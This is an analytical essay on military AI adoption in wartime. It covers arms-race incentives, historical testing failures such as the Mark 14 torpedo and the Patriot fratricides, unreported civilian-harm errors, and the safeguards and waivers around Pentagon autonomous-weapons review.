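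Fear of losing can make v very large. Ukraine's leaders have good reason to value an edge more highly than leaders who can choose when to start a war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, similarly argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, though he admits that there is little evidence yet. He also expects people to overestimate a technology during an early "hype period" and underestimate it later. During the hype period, v looks larger than it is and users are less likely to look for errors. Hegseth has told officials to weigh risks as if at war, which means using a wartime value of v even in peacetime.

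### Who bears the cost

Horowitz's argument from self-interest applies best to weapons that can harm their own users, such as a drone swarm that turns back on the unit that launched it. A targeting system that mistakes a school for a naval facility doesn't endanger the headquarters that relied on it. Horowitz conceded to Schneider that the training and incentives of troops in the field don't necessarily apply to senior leaders. He worries more about leaders who trust their software too much than about rogue swarms.

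When a system is cheap, its failures can also seem less serious than they are. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That is sensible when a drone worth a few hundred dollars crashes, but it ignores the harm to a civilian driver if the drone mistakes their van for an army truck.

Forces take civilian harm into account when something makes them do so, such as a law they expect courts to enforce, an ally's objections, or staff whose job is to estimate it. The end of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2025 removed many such staff. In the model, a change like this can lead two forces to field an AI system when they would otherwise have waited, even with no new weapon or threat.

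Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that the wrong people now decide how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that experts should measure a risk and that society should decide how much of it to accept. During the Cold War, he proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and their allies of using talk of a race with China to set much looser limits for themselves. They also argue that hasty adoption could weaken the United States, because enemies can exploit flaws in its systems. If so, a stronger enemy makes an untested system more dangerous to its owner, as well as making speed more attractive.

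Democratic limits would still leave out civilians in an enemy's city. Starr's method relies on the people who bear a risk having some say in it, and these civilians have no vote in the country that attacks them.

### What each side can see

With v at 10 and c at 4, a force gains nothing in a single decision from watching its enemy, because fielding is better whatever the enemy does. Watching can become useful if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose a force that fields alone gains only 3 before subtracting c, which is still 4, and a force that faces an enemy's system without one still loses 10. If the enemy waits, fielding brings −1, so waiting is better. If the enemy fields, fielding brings −4 and waiting brings −10, so each side does best by doing what the other does.

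A side that can't see has to guess. If p is the chance that the enemy will field, then on average

- fielding brings −1 − 3p
- waiting brings −10p

and fielding is better as soon as p exceeds one in seven. Two forces that would both rather wait may therefore both field because each has a modest suspicion of the other. For this reason, it matters how leaders talk. Scharre advised states to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", since such claims could encourage others to take shortcuts. Hegseth used the phrase in his strategy, and a rival who read it would have good grounds for putting p above one in seven.

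Being able to see what the enemy does also helps when both sides face the same choice repeatedly. With the original numbers, a side that breaks an unspoken truce gains 6 points in each round until its enemy notices and responds, after which both lose 4 a round. If the enemy notices after one round, two rounds of losses wipe out the gain, but if it takes five rounds to notice, eight rounds of losses are needed.

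Software is easy to hide, and Scharre points out that AI systems can't be counted the way ships and missiles can. A drone with a learned tracker can look just like one without, and an update that removes a safety limit doesn't change a system's appearance. An enemy may not learn of the change until the system behaves differently in combat.

Openness can also backfire. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about skill raises the danger because it shows a team how close its rivals are. Scharre wants states to be open about how they test, and thinks spending on testing facilities would convince rivals more than statements would. A force could describe its testing rules without revealing how well its systems perform. Horowitz suggests an agreement to share information about incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Rivals at peace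 share an interest in this, since neither wants an accident to start a war. Once they are fighting, each gains from the other's failures and has good reason to hide its own.

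## What war does to the testing of new weapons

In peacetime, engineers test a weapon by firing it on a range, at targets they have chosen, as often as the budget allows. War can cut these trials short because commanders want the weapon at once, but it also produces thousands of uses against a real enemy, which no range could reproduce. "Testing in combat" can mean that a force skipped its trials, or that it learned from fighting what trials would have taken years to teach. The argument's fourth premise, that war weakens testing, is true only if forces lose more from shortened trials than they learn from combat.

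### The Mark 14 torpedo

The United States entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that rarely sank ships. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to sense a steel hull overhead and go off beneath the ship, where the blast could break its keel. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, reports that the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance approved the torpedo after two live shots, one of which failed. Money was short, and secrecy kept most of the Navy away from the project. According to Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. In practice shots, an upward-pointing camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and testers counted a shot as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship.

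The Mark 14 torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its setting, so it could pass under the target ship. The depth recorder used in trials could not reveal this because it sat where water rushing past the torpedo gave a false pressure reading. It therefore erred in the same way as the depth control it was supposed to check.

Submarine captains began reporting torpedo failures in December 1941. In 45 attacks during the first weeks of the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines, they fired at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships. The bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor, and the team blamed the crews. Nobody ran a controlled test until June 1942, when Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had torpedoes fired into fishing nets off Australia to see how deep they ran. By then submarines had fired more than 800 in combat. An article from the Naval Submarine League describes the test as a risk to Lockwood's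 career, because he had no specific approval for it.

The bureau accepted the result that August, but correcting the depth exposed another fault. The magnetic exploder set off many torpedoes before they reached the target. Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, had it switched off in the summer of 1943, and torpedoes then began to hit hulls without exploding. A square hit was the most likely to fail, because the impact disabled the firing mechanism. Lockwood's men found this out by firing torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii and taking apart one that had not exploded. Finding all three faults took 21 months of war. The historian Clay Blair, whom Zimmerman (2013) quotes, wrote that people in the field had found and fixed each one over the bureau's "stubborn opposition".

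The bureau had already skipped trials in the 1920s and 1930s, so war did not cause the lack of them, but it did affect how people used the torpedo. Because stocks were low, the Navy told captains to rely on the magnetic exploder, which in theory needed only one torpedo per ship. Off Luzon they used 32 for each ship they sank. Firing a few into a net in the first month would have saved far more torpedoes than it used. According to Matthews, the Navy had also stopped needing the magnetic exploder before the war. It had planned to use submarines against armoured battleships, then made sinking merchant ships their main mission. A simple contact exploder would have been enough for that, but the Navy never revised the requirement.

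The fighting eventually led to stricter testing. In 1943 the bureau's chief ordered that no torpedo device become standard until testers had tried it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system, had been in service for 19 years when it shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computer classifies objects on the radar by their flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

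The army psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley warned the Army about this in 1992, without success.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both airmen died. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

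- The classification criteria were very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and not just those that Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's signal with a friendly code, had a fault that the cockpit probably did not show.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
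- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on false alarms.

If they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until a person changed the setting. According to Hawley, this precaution failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on an American F-18 fighter and killed its pilot. The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot in the rush.

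The operators knew their drills and could read their screens, but they did not know how broad the criteria were or, in the second case, how two settings interacted. Both facts were easy to explain, and a label reading "Ready means fire" would have fitted beside the switch.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's performance against Iraqi missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, which was only about one for every 20,000 sorties but two of the eleven targets it engaged.

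Trials were unlikely to reproduce an error this rare. At one shootdown in 20,000 sorties, an exercise with 100 friendly flights would have had about a one-in-200 chance of producing one. Testers can still look for the weaknesses that lead to shootdowns, and training exercises had repeatedly shown that the electronic identification system performed badly. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Hawley, later tests of Patriot software still produced errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script.

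Combat had also given the Army too much confidence. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute in which two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology challenged official Army studies of how well Patriot had worked. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. But none of those aircraft was lost, and the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

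### Software updates from the front

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that accidents with military software begin long before battle, when contractors write the software for years with little input from the people who will use it. In 1991, a Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery had failed to intercept it because of a timing error in its software that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long without a restart. Ding contrasts this with the 2021 airlift from Kabul, where developers reduced the risk of accidents by working with users to keep updating the software.

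Ukraine has taken this approach further than any other country. Ruzic describes developers working close to combat units, and small firms, volunteer engineers and soldiers operating as a single system. Operators report problems, and developers send out corrections while the fighting continues. New products pass through the government's Brave1 cluster and reach units within weeks. Kreps (2025) reports in *AI on the Frontline* that updates to Delta, the software in which Ukrainian commanders combine drone, satellite and sensor data, arrive in days rather than months. German contractors also send software updates straight to the front, and a Ukrainian scheme launched in July 2025 invites Western manufacturers to test their systems there.

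The published figures cover the speed and scale of this work better than its quality. The Bumblebee, the AI-guided drone from Eric Schmidt's venture, made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025 and has made thousands since. That many flights can reveal faults that a short trial would probably miss. If a fault brings down the drone on one flight in a hundred, a trial of three flights has about a 3% chance of showing it, while 1,000 combat flights would show it about ten times.

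Frequent updates reduce this advantage, because each new version starts with no record of its own. If the developer changed the software ten times during those 1,000 flights, each version flew only about 100 times. A version that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. Developers therefore have little evidence of whether this week's version is worse than last week's, unless they also run both on the same stored video.

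A force is in more danger if it gives up what already works. Kuo, in *Dangerous Changes* (2022), finds that innovation is most likely to weaken a military when its commitments exceed its resources and it strips existing capabilities to pay for new ones without clear evidence that they are effective. His main case is the British Army's investment in tanks between the world wars and its later performance in North Africa. Ukraine is overstretched, but it has kept training drone pilots by the tens of thousands, so units can go back to flying by hand if an update fails. A headquarters that had let its image analysts go because software did their work would have no such fallback.

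### Errors that nobody reports

Drone operators know when they have missed a truck and have every reason to complain. Friendly-fire losses attract even more attention. After Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft, the Air Force barred them from firing without its approval, even in self-defence, and boards in two countries investigated.

If a drone hits a baker's van that the software has labelled an army truck, the video shows a direct hit. Unless someone on the ground reports otherwise, the unit will record a destroyed truck. Suppose drones attack 1,000 vehicles that the software has marked as military:

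| What happened | True number | Number in the unit's log |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 250 | 250 |
| Hit a military vehicle | 700 | 745 |
| Hit a civilian vehicle | 50 | 5 |

In this example, the unit learns of only five of the 50 civilian vehicles. Its log records 0.7% of hits as mistakes, when the real figure is 6.7%. If developers then train the network on the strike videos, they will give it 45 more examples of civilian vehicles labelled as military.

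Complaints from operators can also make this kind of error more common. The recogniser described earlier spots 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary trucks. In a district with 20 launchers and 2,000 trucks, on average it misses one launcher and wrongly flags 40 trucks. Suppose operators complain about missed launchers, and developers lower the score at which the software flags a vehicle. It now spots 99% of launchers but wrongly flags 5% of trucks. The operators are satisfied because it misses almost no launchers, but it now wrongly flags 100 trucks.

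Some civilian deaths are too conspicuous to miss, because an airline knows which of its flights is missing and parents know which school their children were in. The US Navy had to investigate after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and a UN mission examined the strike on the school in Minab. But an attacker may never learn of the death of one driver on a road behind enemy lines. A second drone can film the strike from above, but the video can't show who was driving or what was in the van. AI guidance makes strikes harder to check, because pilots need it most when jamming has cut the link to the drone, and without that link the drone can't send back video of its last seconds.

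People also shape their reports to protect themselves. Cox describes submarine captains who switched off the magnetic exploder against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify the extra torpedoes they fired. An official tally in mid-1943 listed only nine failures of contact exploders in more than 1,800 shots, which helped the bureau keep believing in its weapon.

Kreps recommends that every AI recommendation carry a record of the time, the model version, the thresholds and the supporting evidence. If the software flagged a baker's van as a target, investigators could use this record to tell which version did so, but they would need a local report, a hospital list or a visit to the site to learn that the van belonged to a baker. Combat feedback is therefore least likely to correct failures of distinction, the duty to attack only military targets.

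### New enemies, seasons and terrain

A test score for an image recogniser is an average over the conditions in the test pictures:

average error = Σ (share of pictures in condition i) × (error rate in condition i)

Suppose a recogniser mislabels 2% of vehicles in summer fields and 20% of vehicles in snow. If 95% of the test pictures show summer fields and 5% show snow, its average error is 2.9%. In January, when 90% of the vehicles stand in snow, the same software gets 18.2% wrong. Conditions missing from the test pictures, such as a new kind of camouflage net, don't affect the score. The enemy will try to find the conditions with the highest error rates and create more of them.

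Simpler devices have also failed when used in new places. According to another article from the Naval Submarine League, neither the American nor the German navy tested its magnetic exploder in latitudes where the earth's magnetic field differed greatly from the field at home. Matthews reports that in some waters the Mark 14's exploder went off as soon as it armed, because it reacted to the earth's field instead of a ship's. But engineers knew which quantity mattered, and the bureau eventually sent the fleet a formula for the depth setting that included the magnetic latitude and the target's course and width. Nobody can write such a formula for a deep network, because nobody has a full list of the features it relies on. Its users can't tell in advance whether snow, a new paint scheme or a different kind of roof will matter, so they have to test it again whenever the scene changes.

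The version of an AI model installed on an aircraft may also differ from the one that did well in the laboratory. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

Retesting requires recent, correctly labeled pictures, which are scarce in most wars. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that AI needs data and many opportunities for training, while war is rare and unpredictable. Ukraine is an exception because years of continuous fighting have supplied a constant stream of video. But that video shows Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields, so a force that bought the software for a war on Pacific islands would have to redo almost all of the testing.

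### Faulty but not opaque

Opaque software is harder to diagnose than older weapons were, but quicker to modify. Engineers could understand the faults in the Mark 14 torpedo and Patriot. Once the Navy had a torpedo that failed to explode, its mechanics took the exploder apart, found the weak part and made a better one. The British board could identify Patriot's criteria as too broad. With a learned model, investigators can establish that it mistakes vans for trucks without finding a part or rule that explains the error. Developers can retrain the model within days, far faster than the Navy repaired its torpedo, but retraining may change other behaviour too, as with the drone trackers.

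In both cases, standards were already lax before the war. The Navy approved its torpedo in peacetime, and the Army had known about Patriot's identification problem for years. Similarly, the Pentagon cut its testing office in 2025, before the war with Iran. War made matters worse in some ways, because torpedoes were scarce, equipment was still in transit and crews had a minute to decide. But it also forced the Navy to run the tests it had avoided for 15 years.

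The fourth premise is therefore too broad. Thousands of flights against a real enemy are probably a better test of whether a drone hits the vehicle it is chasing than any peacetime trial, provided that developers keep track of versions. But combat is a worse test of whether the vehicle was military, because often nobody finds out. On a range, engineers can park a baker's van among the army trucks and know which one it is.

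## Which standard to demand: explanation, test results or trained users

Because combat often hides mistakes about civilians, a force should decide what evidence it will accept before it takes a system to war. Proposals usually start from one of three standards:

- explanation: users and investigators can obtain the reasons for an output
- test results: the system has proved reliable in conditions like those in which the force will use it
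- trained users: the people who work with the system have learned its habits, as a handler learns an animal's

A force could demand all three, but each takes time and money, and the most accurate system may be one that nobody can explain.

### Reasons or results

Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that defence organisations need to know what happens inside a system to use it safely. They attribute part of the opacity to companies, which often keep their methods secret to protect a competitive advantage. They propose contracts that keep the system closed to the market but let trusted government partners inspect it. Those partners could then examine the code and training data, but this would not help with weights that the supplier's own engineers can't interpret. Lindelauf and Meerveld leave open how much explanation is enough, because it depends on the operation, the law and whether the user is,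 for example, a drone operator or a commander.

British policy puts results first. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), which covers AI from personnel software to weapons, concedes that explaining an individual decision can be "difficult or impossible". It continues, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." Testers can measure how often a system fails without knowing why, and officials can weigh that risk against the benefit.

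Medicine offers a precedent for relying on results without an explanation, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But a targeting system, unlike aspirin, faces an enemy who changes vehicles, camouflage and tactics to defeat it. The case for relying on results is therefore strong only while the tests stay up to date.

### Wood's handlers

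Wood argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people come to trust a machine through familiarity more than transparency. Pilots can sense that something is wrong with an aircraft before they can name the fault. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave that way.

Wood thinks explanations are overrated. He argues that an explanation helps only users who already trust the system enough to believe it. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, they may trust the system less than if it had given none. When a system gives no reasons, it is at least clear to users that they must judge for themselves. Wood still expects explanations to help people who already know a system well.

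His alternative is modelled on soldiers who work with combat dogs. The future handler joins while developers are still training the system, sees the data and the mistakes, and tries to break it. If the system recognises launchers, the handler might photograph flatbed trucks at dusk, half covered or beside cranes, until it fails. In the field, an officer can order a task, but the handler decides whether conditions are safe for the system and halts the strike if they are not. Afterwards the handler helps engineers diagnose any errors and has a say in retraining. Wood compares a force that skips this to someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey a stranger.

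This approach suits urgent decisions, because a practised handler can act on a gut feeling without reading anything. It also makes clear who is responsible. But Wood himself points out several limits:

- Handlers can't be sure how a system will behave in a new environment.
- An error can spread across many networked machines, unlike a dog's.
- Familiar owners do not always predict their pets' behaviour better, so handlers need some technical knowledge too.
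- Soldiers can become too attached. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

He calls his account a sketch, and he cites no experiment in which handlers predicted an AI system's failures better than other users did.

A handler may work with the same dog for years, but forces now update AI software often, so a user's instincts may fit an earlier version. Users also need to find out when the system was wrong. They can do this in training, where someone has labelled the pictures, but often can't in combat, so they may gain confidence from hundreds of approvals without gaining skill.

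### System A or System B

Suppose two systems tell military vehicles from civilian ones. System A correctly identifies 95% of each kind, but nobody can explain its answers. System B correctly identifies 85% and shows the measurements and rules behind each answer. Both figures come from tests in open desert. Real choices are often less stark, because an explainable model is sometimes as accurate as an opaque one.

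The table shows what each system would flag as military in a stretch of desert with 180 military and 20 civilian vehicles, and in a city district with 20 military and 980 civilian ones.

| Setting and accuracy | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Desert, A at 95% | 171 | 1 |
| Desert, B at 85% | 153 | 3 |
| City, A at 95% | 19 | 49 |
| City, B at 85% | 17 | 147 |
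| City, A at 70% | 14 | 294 |

In the desert, the force should field A because it finds 18 more military vehicles than B and flags fewer civilian ones. Requiring explanations there would therefore put more civilians in danger.

If both accuracy figures also held in the city, A would still be better. But 49 of its 68 flags would be civilian vehicles, so a person would have to check every flag from either system. The reasons B gives might make those checks more effective. But if reviewers caught 40% of A's mistakes by looking at the picture, they would have to catch more than 80% of B's for B to leave fewer civilians at risk. In the vehicle-choice experiment described earlier, a fuller display barely helped students reject wrong advice.

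The larger problem is that nobody has tested whether A is still 95% accurate in a city, where vehicles stand in shadow, under awnings and behind one another. If its accuracy fell to 70% there, it would flag 294 civilian vehicles. B's accuracy would probably fall too, but people can read its rules in advance. If one rule treats distance from buildings as a sign that a vehicle is military, an officer can see before the first flight that the rule will not work downtown, and an engineer can change it.

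Nobody can inspect A in this way, but a unit can test it again. It could photograph 20 vehicles of known type in a similar city on its own side of the front. A system that is still 95% accurate would make four or more mistakes less than 2% of the time, while one that is now 70% accurate would do so about 89% of the time. A test this small can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a slight one. Neither system is ready for use in the city until someone has run this test on it.

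Suppose the enemy then deploys inflatable launchers in the desert. Both systems flag them because they have the right shape. System A's test score remains 95% because the test pictures contained no decoys, and its users notice only that the targets their missiles hit don't burn. System B's users can read that it relied on length, outline and wheel spacing and did not use heat, so they can start looking for warm engines the same day. A's developers can retrain it, but they first need pictures of known decoys.

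The force should therefore prefer B at this point, or at least stop relying on A alone. But B's openness also lets an enemy who captures a copy read exactly what a decoy has to look like.

A force could also run B alongside A and watch how often they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the expected share of disagreements in the desert is

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 18.5%

The unit could tell from a jump to 40% that something had changed, even if nobody knew what any of the vehicles really were. But this check would miss the inflatable launchers, which fool both systems in the same way, so the unit would still need B's reasons or an alert handler.

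### People are opaque too

Wood objects that people are opaque too. Armies trust their analysts without being able to see into their minds, so it may seem unfair to demand more of software.

One difference is that investigators can question an analyst. They can ask which picture she used, what made her doubt it and whether anyone was hurrying her, then compare her answers with the logs and other people's accounts. Her commander can retrain her, remove her or send her to a court martial, which gives her a reason to take care. Wood and Rebera accept that software can take over a person's tasks but never the person's responsibility for them.

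People can also be sincere about their reasons and still be wrong. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason and, when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. Software is easier to examine in one respect, because engineers can repeat a decision with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a human analyst. If a force has stored the model and the picture, engineers can replace the warehouse in the picture with a school, run the model again and see what it would have answered.

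Investigators should treat a human explanation, like a machine's, as a lead to check. The stronger reason to keep people in charge is that they can be held responsible for what they did. Holding them responsible is fair only if they could have foreseen the failure. A handler who sent System A into a city despite its poor test results there deserves blame. If headquarters ordered A into the city without testing it there, most of the blame belongs to headquarters.

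### Matching the standard to the stakes

A single standard for every use would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. The ICRC wants limits on how long, how widely and on what scale people use autonomous weapons, and a simple formula shows why such limits matter:

expected civilian vehicles flagged = error rate × civilian vehicles seen per hour × hours of use

Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes 5% of the civilian vehicles it sees for targets. If it spends half an hour over a trench line where two pass each hour, it will wrongly flag an average of one every 20 flights. If it spends four hours over a town where it sees 300 an hour, it will wrongly flag an average of 60 per flight. A commander can therefore reduce these errors more than a thousandfold with the same software by changing where and for how long the drone flies.

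The amount of testing can also rise with the stakes. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. The UK Ministry of Defence gives no numbers but requires a level of confidence "commensurate with the risk associated with failure". It also requires limits on a system's behaviour, which may restrict where or when it operates or what it does. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, up to the ministry's second most senior civil servant and sometimes ministers.

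Wood and Rebera argue that the limits should depend on the user as well as the weapon. By default, they say, a commander should not use an opaque system. She should first try to find software that follows fixed rules, delegate work to subordinates or quickly learn more about the system. If she must use it and understands it only a little, she should tightly limit where and when it operates. If she doesn't understand it at all, she should not use it.

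Wood and Rebera give the example of a commander who watches an enemy mobilise. She can manage for now but expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens. If one does, she could let an opaque system launch interceptors at incoming missiles and drones, and make every other decision herself. This is sensible, because such targets are rarely civilian. But she gains permission to use the system when she is overloaded, which is also when she is least able to judge it. To address this, Wood and Rebera rely partly on good character and partly on a superior who withholds such systems from commanders who don't know their own limits. It would be safer if she and her superior agreed on the conditions for using the system while both still had time to think.

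### What Britain and NATO ask for

JSP 936 includes a version of all three standards. On explanation, it says AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". On testing, it says systems "must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" and requires teams to define the setting in which each one will work. If the ministry buys a civilian robot, it must test how performance changes under military conditions. It must also keep separate data for a final check, which should include cases at and beyond the edge of the intended setting.

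The third standard, trained users, appears in the rules on people. Teams must involve users in development and testing, including after software updates and retraining, which partly addresses the worry that a handler's knowledge goes out of date. The ministry also wants training to include unusual cases that force people to return to working without the AI.

Testing a system once is not enough. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use because the data, the enemy or the setting has changed. JSP 936 requires the ministry to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and to renew its assurance whenever a model changes. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, later guidance for industry, issued in 2026, treats assurance as a repeating cycle and asks for evidence about whole systems, not just models' scores.

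Under the principles that NATO members adopted in 2021, AI applications "will be appropriately understandable and transparent". They will have "explicit, well-defined use cases", and members will test them within those uses throughout their working lives. People must also be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO kept these principles when it revised its strategy in 2024. It also called for facilities to test AI under varied technical and operational conditions, but said it was vital to use the newest AI "as soon as possible".

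These texts would help a force ask the right questions about Systems A and B but not choose between them, because none sets a minimum accuracy, a number of trials or a required kind of explanation. The Cove, an Australian Army education site, compares the wording on human control and quotes "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. Someone still has to decide what is appropriate, and may have little time to do so in a war.

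JSP 936 also leaves room to fall short. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the risk, and officials may trade ethical risks against operational effectiveness if they identify and manage those risks. This flexibility is reasonable for a new technology, but a commander under pressure could use it to justify doing less.

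### Setting the standard before a war

Amoroso and colleagues want states to write their requirements into a treaty. Given the rivalry between the major powers, they doubt this will happen soon, so as a fallback they propose national doctrine and military manuals, which might eventually grow into international custom. Lindelauf and Meerveld urge forces not to speed up deployment out of fear of falling behind.

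Amoroso and colleagues propose three measures for decision-support systems:

- Designers should build in delays before high-stakes judgements, flag situations in which people are likely to rely too heavily on the software, and avoid overloading the screen.
- States should define who is responsible for what when a system is designed, fielded and used.
- Training should teach "reflective skepticism" as well as procedures, partly because people tend to accept advice that fits their existing stereotypes.

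The last of these corrects a possible weakness in Wood's approach. Handlers may become complacent if they have only watched a system succeed, but will probably be sceptical of it if they have spent months trying to break it. The proposed delays suit a planned strike on a fixed building, such as the school in Minab, but not intercepting a missile in flight, so a manual would have to specify which decisions they cover.

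Standards set in peacetime also have problems. The people who write them can't foresee every emergency, and armed forces may soon abandon a rule that proves unworkable in war. Peacetime policy isn't always cautious either, as Hegseth's prewar strategy showed.

A force could write its emergency exceptions in advance and attach a restriction to each. For example, a manual might normally require 300 recent test pictures from similar terrain. In an emergency, a commander could use the system after 100, but only away from towns, for an hour at a time and with a person confirming each target.

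## Testing offices, approval reviews and their waivers

Emergency exceptions stay rare only if few people can grant them and someone independent checks what happens afterwards. The United States is the best-documented case because the Pentagon publishes its main policy on autonomous weapons. It has changed many of the rules and offices around that policy since 2025. Four safeguards apply to the Pentagon's AI systems, each with a different weak point.

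| Safeguard | Where it comes from | How the Pentagon can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | A Pentagon directive | The deputy secretary can waive it |
| Independent operational testing | An act of Congress | The secretary can cut the testers' staff |
| Responsible AI tenets | A 2021 memorandum | Project teams can leave them out |
| Limits set by a supplier | A contract | The Pentagon can change supplier |

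### Two approvals and one exception

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop".

A new autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, are among the three both times. The head of research joins them before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. Before development, they check that the design keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that realistic tests are planned.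 Before fielding, they check that the tests allowed for enemy countermeasures, that trained operators can understand the controls, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and that lawyers have finished their weapons review.

A drone that circles over a district, picks out missile launchers and attacks them needs both approvals. If a pilot has to draw a box round a truck before the drone will follow it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs neither, even if its tracker is just as opaque. Maven doesn't need the senior review either, because an officer chooses the target. The review therefore leaves out much of the opaque software that armed forces use. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

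The directive also exempts weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, if they target only objects, not people, and an operator can stop them. Patriot's automatic mode, which killed three allied airmen in 2003, would probably qualify. Exempt weapons still need tests and a legal review.

Any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", so an official who wants a weapon can try to bypass the other reviewers. The directive doesn't define an urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require anyone to hold the review later. The separate rules on testing and legal review still apply, but the waiver removes the step at which officials from outside the service that wants the weapon confirm that this work is complete.

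The public can't tell how often the Pentagon has used the exception. In 2023, a spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yearly reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give every administration a regular chance to loosen them.

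In a targeting manual revised in April, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

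### Half the testers

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 to make the evaluation of weapons independent of the people who want to buy them. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides what further tests a weapon needs after a change.

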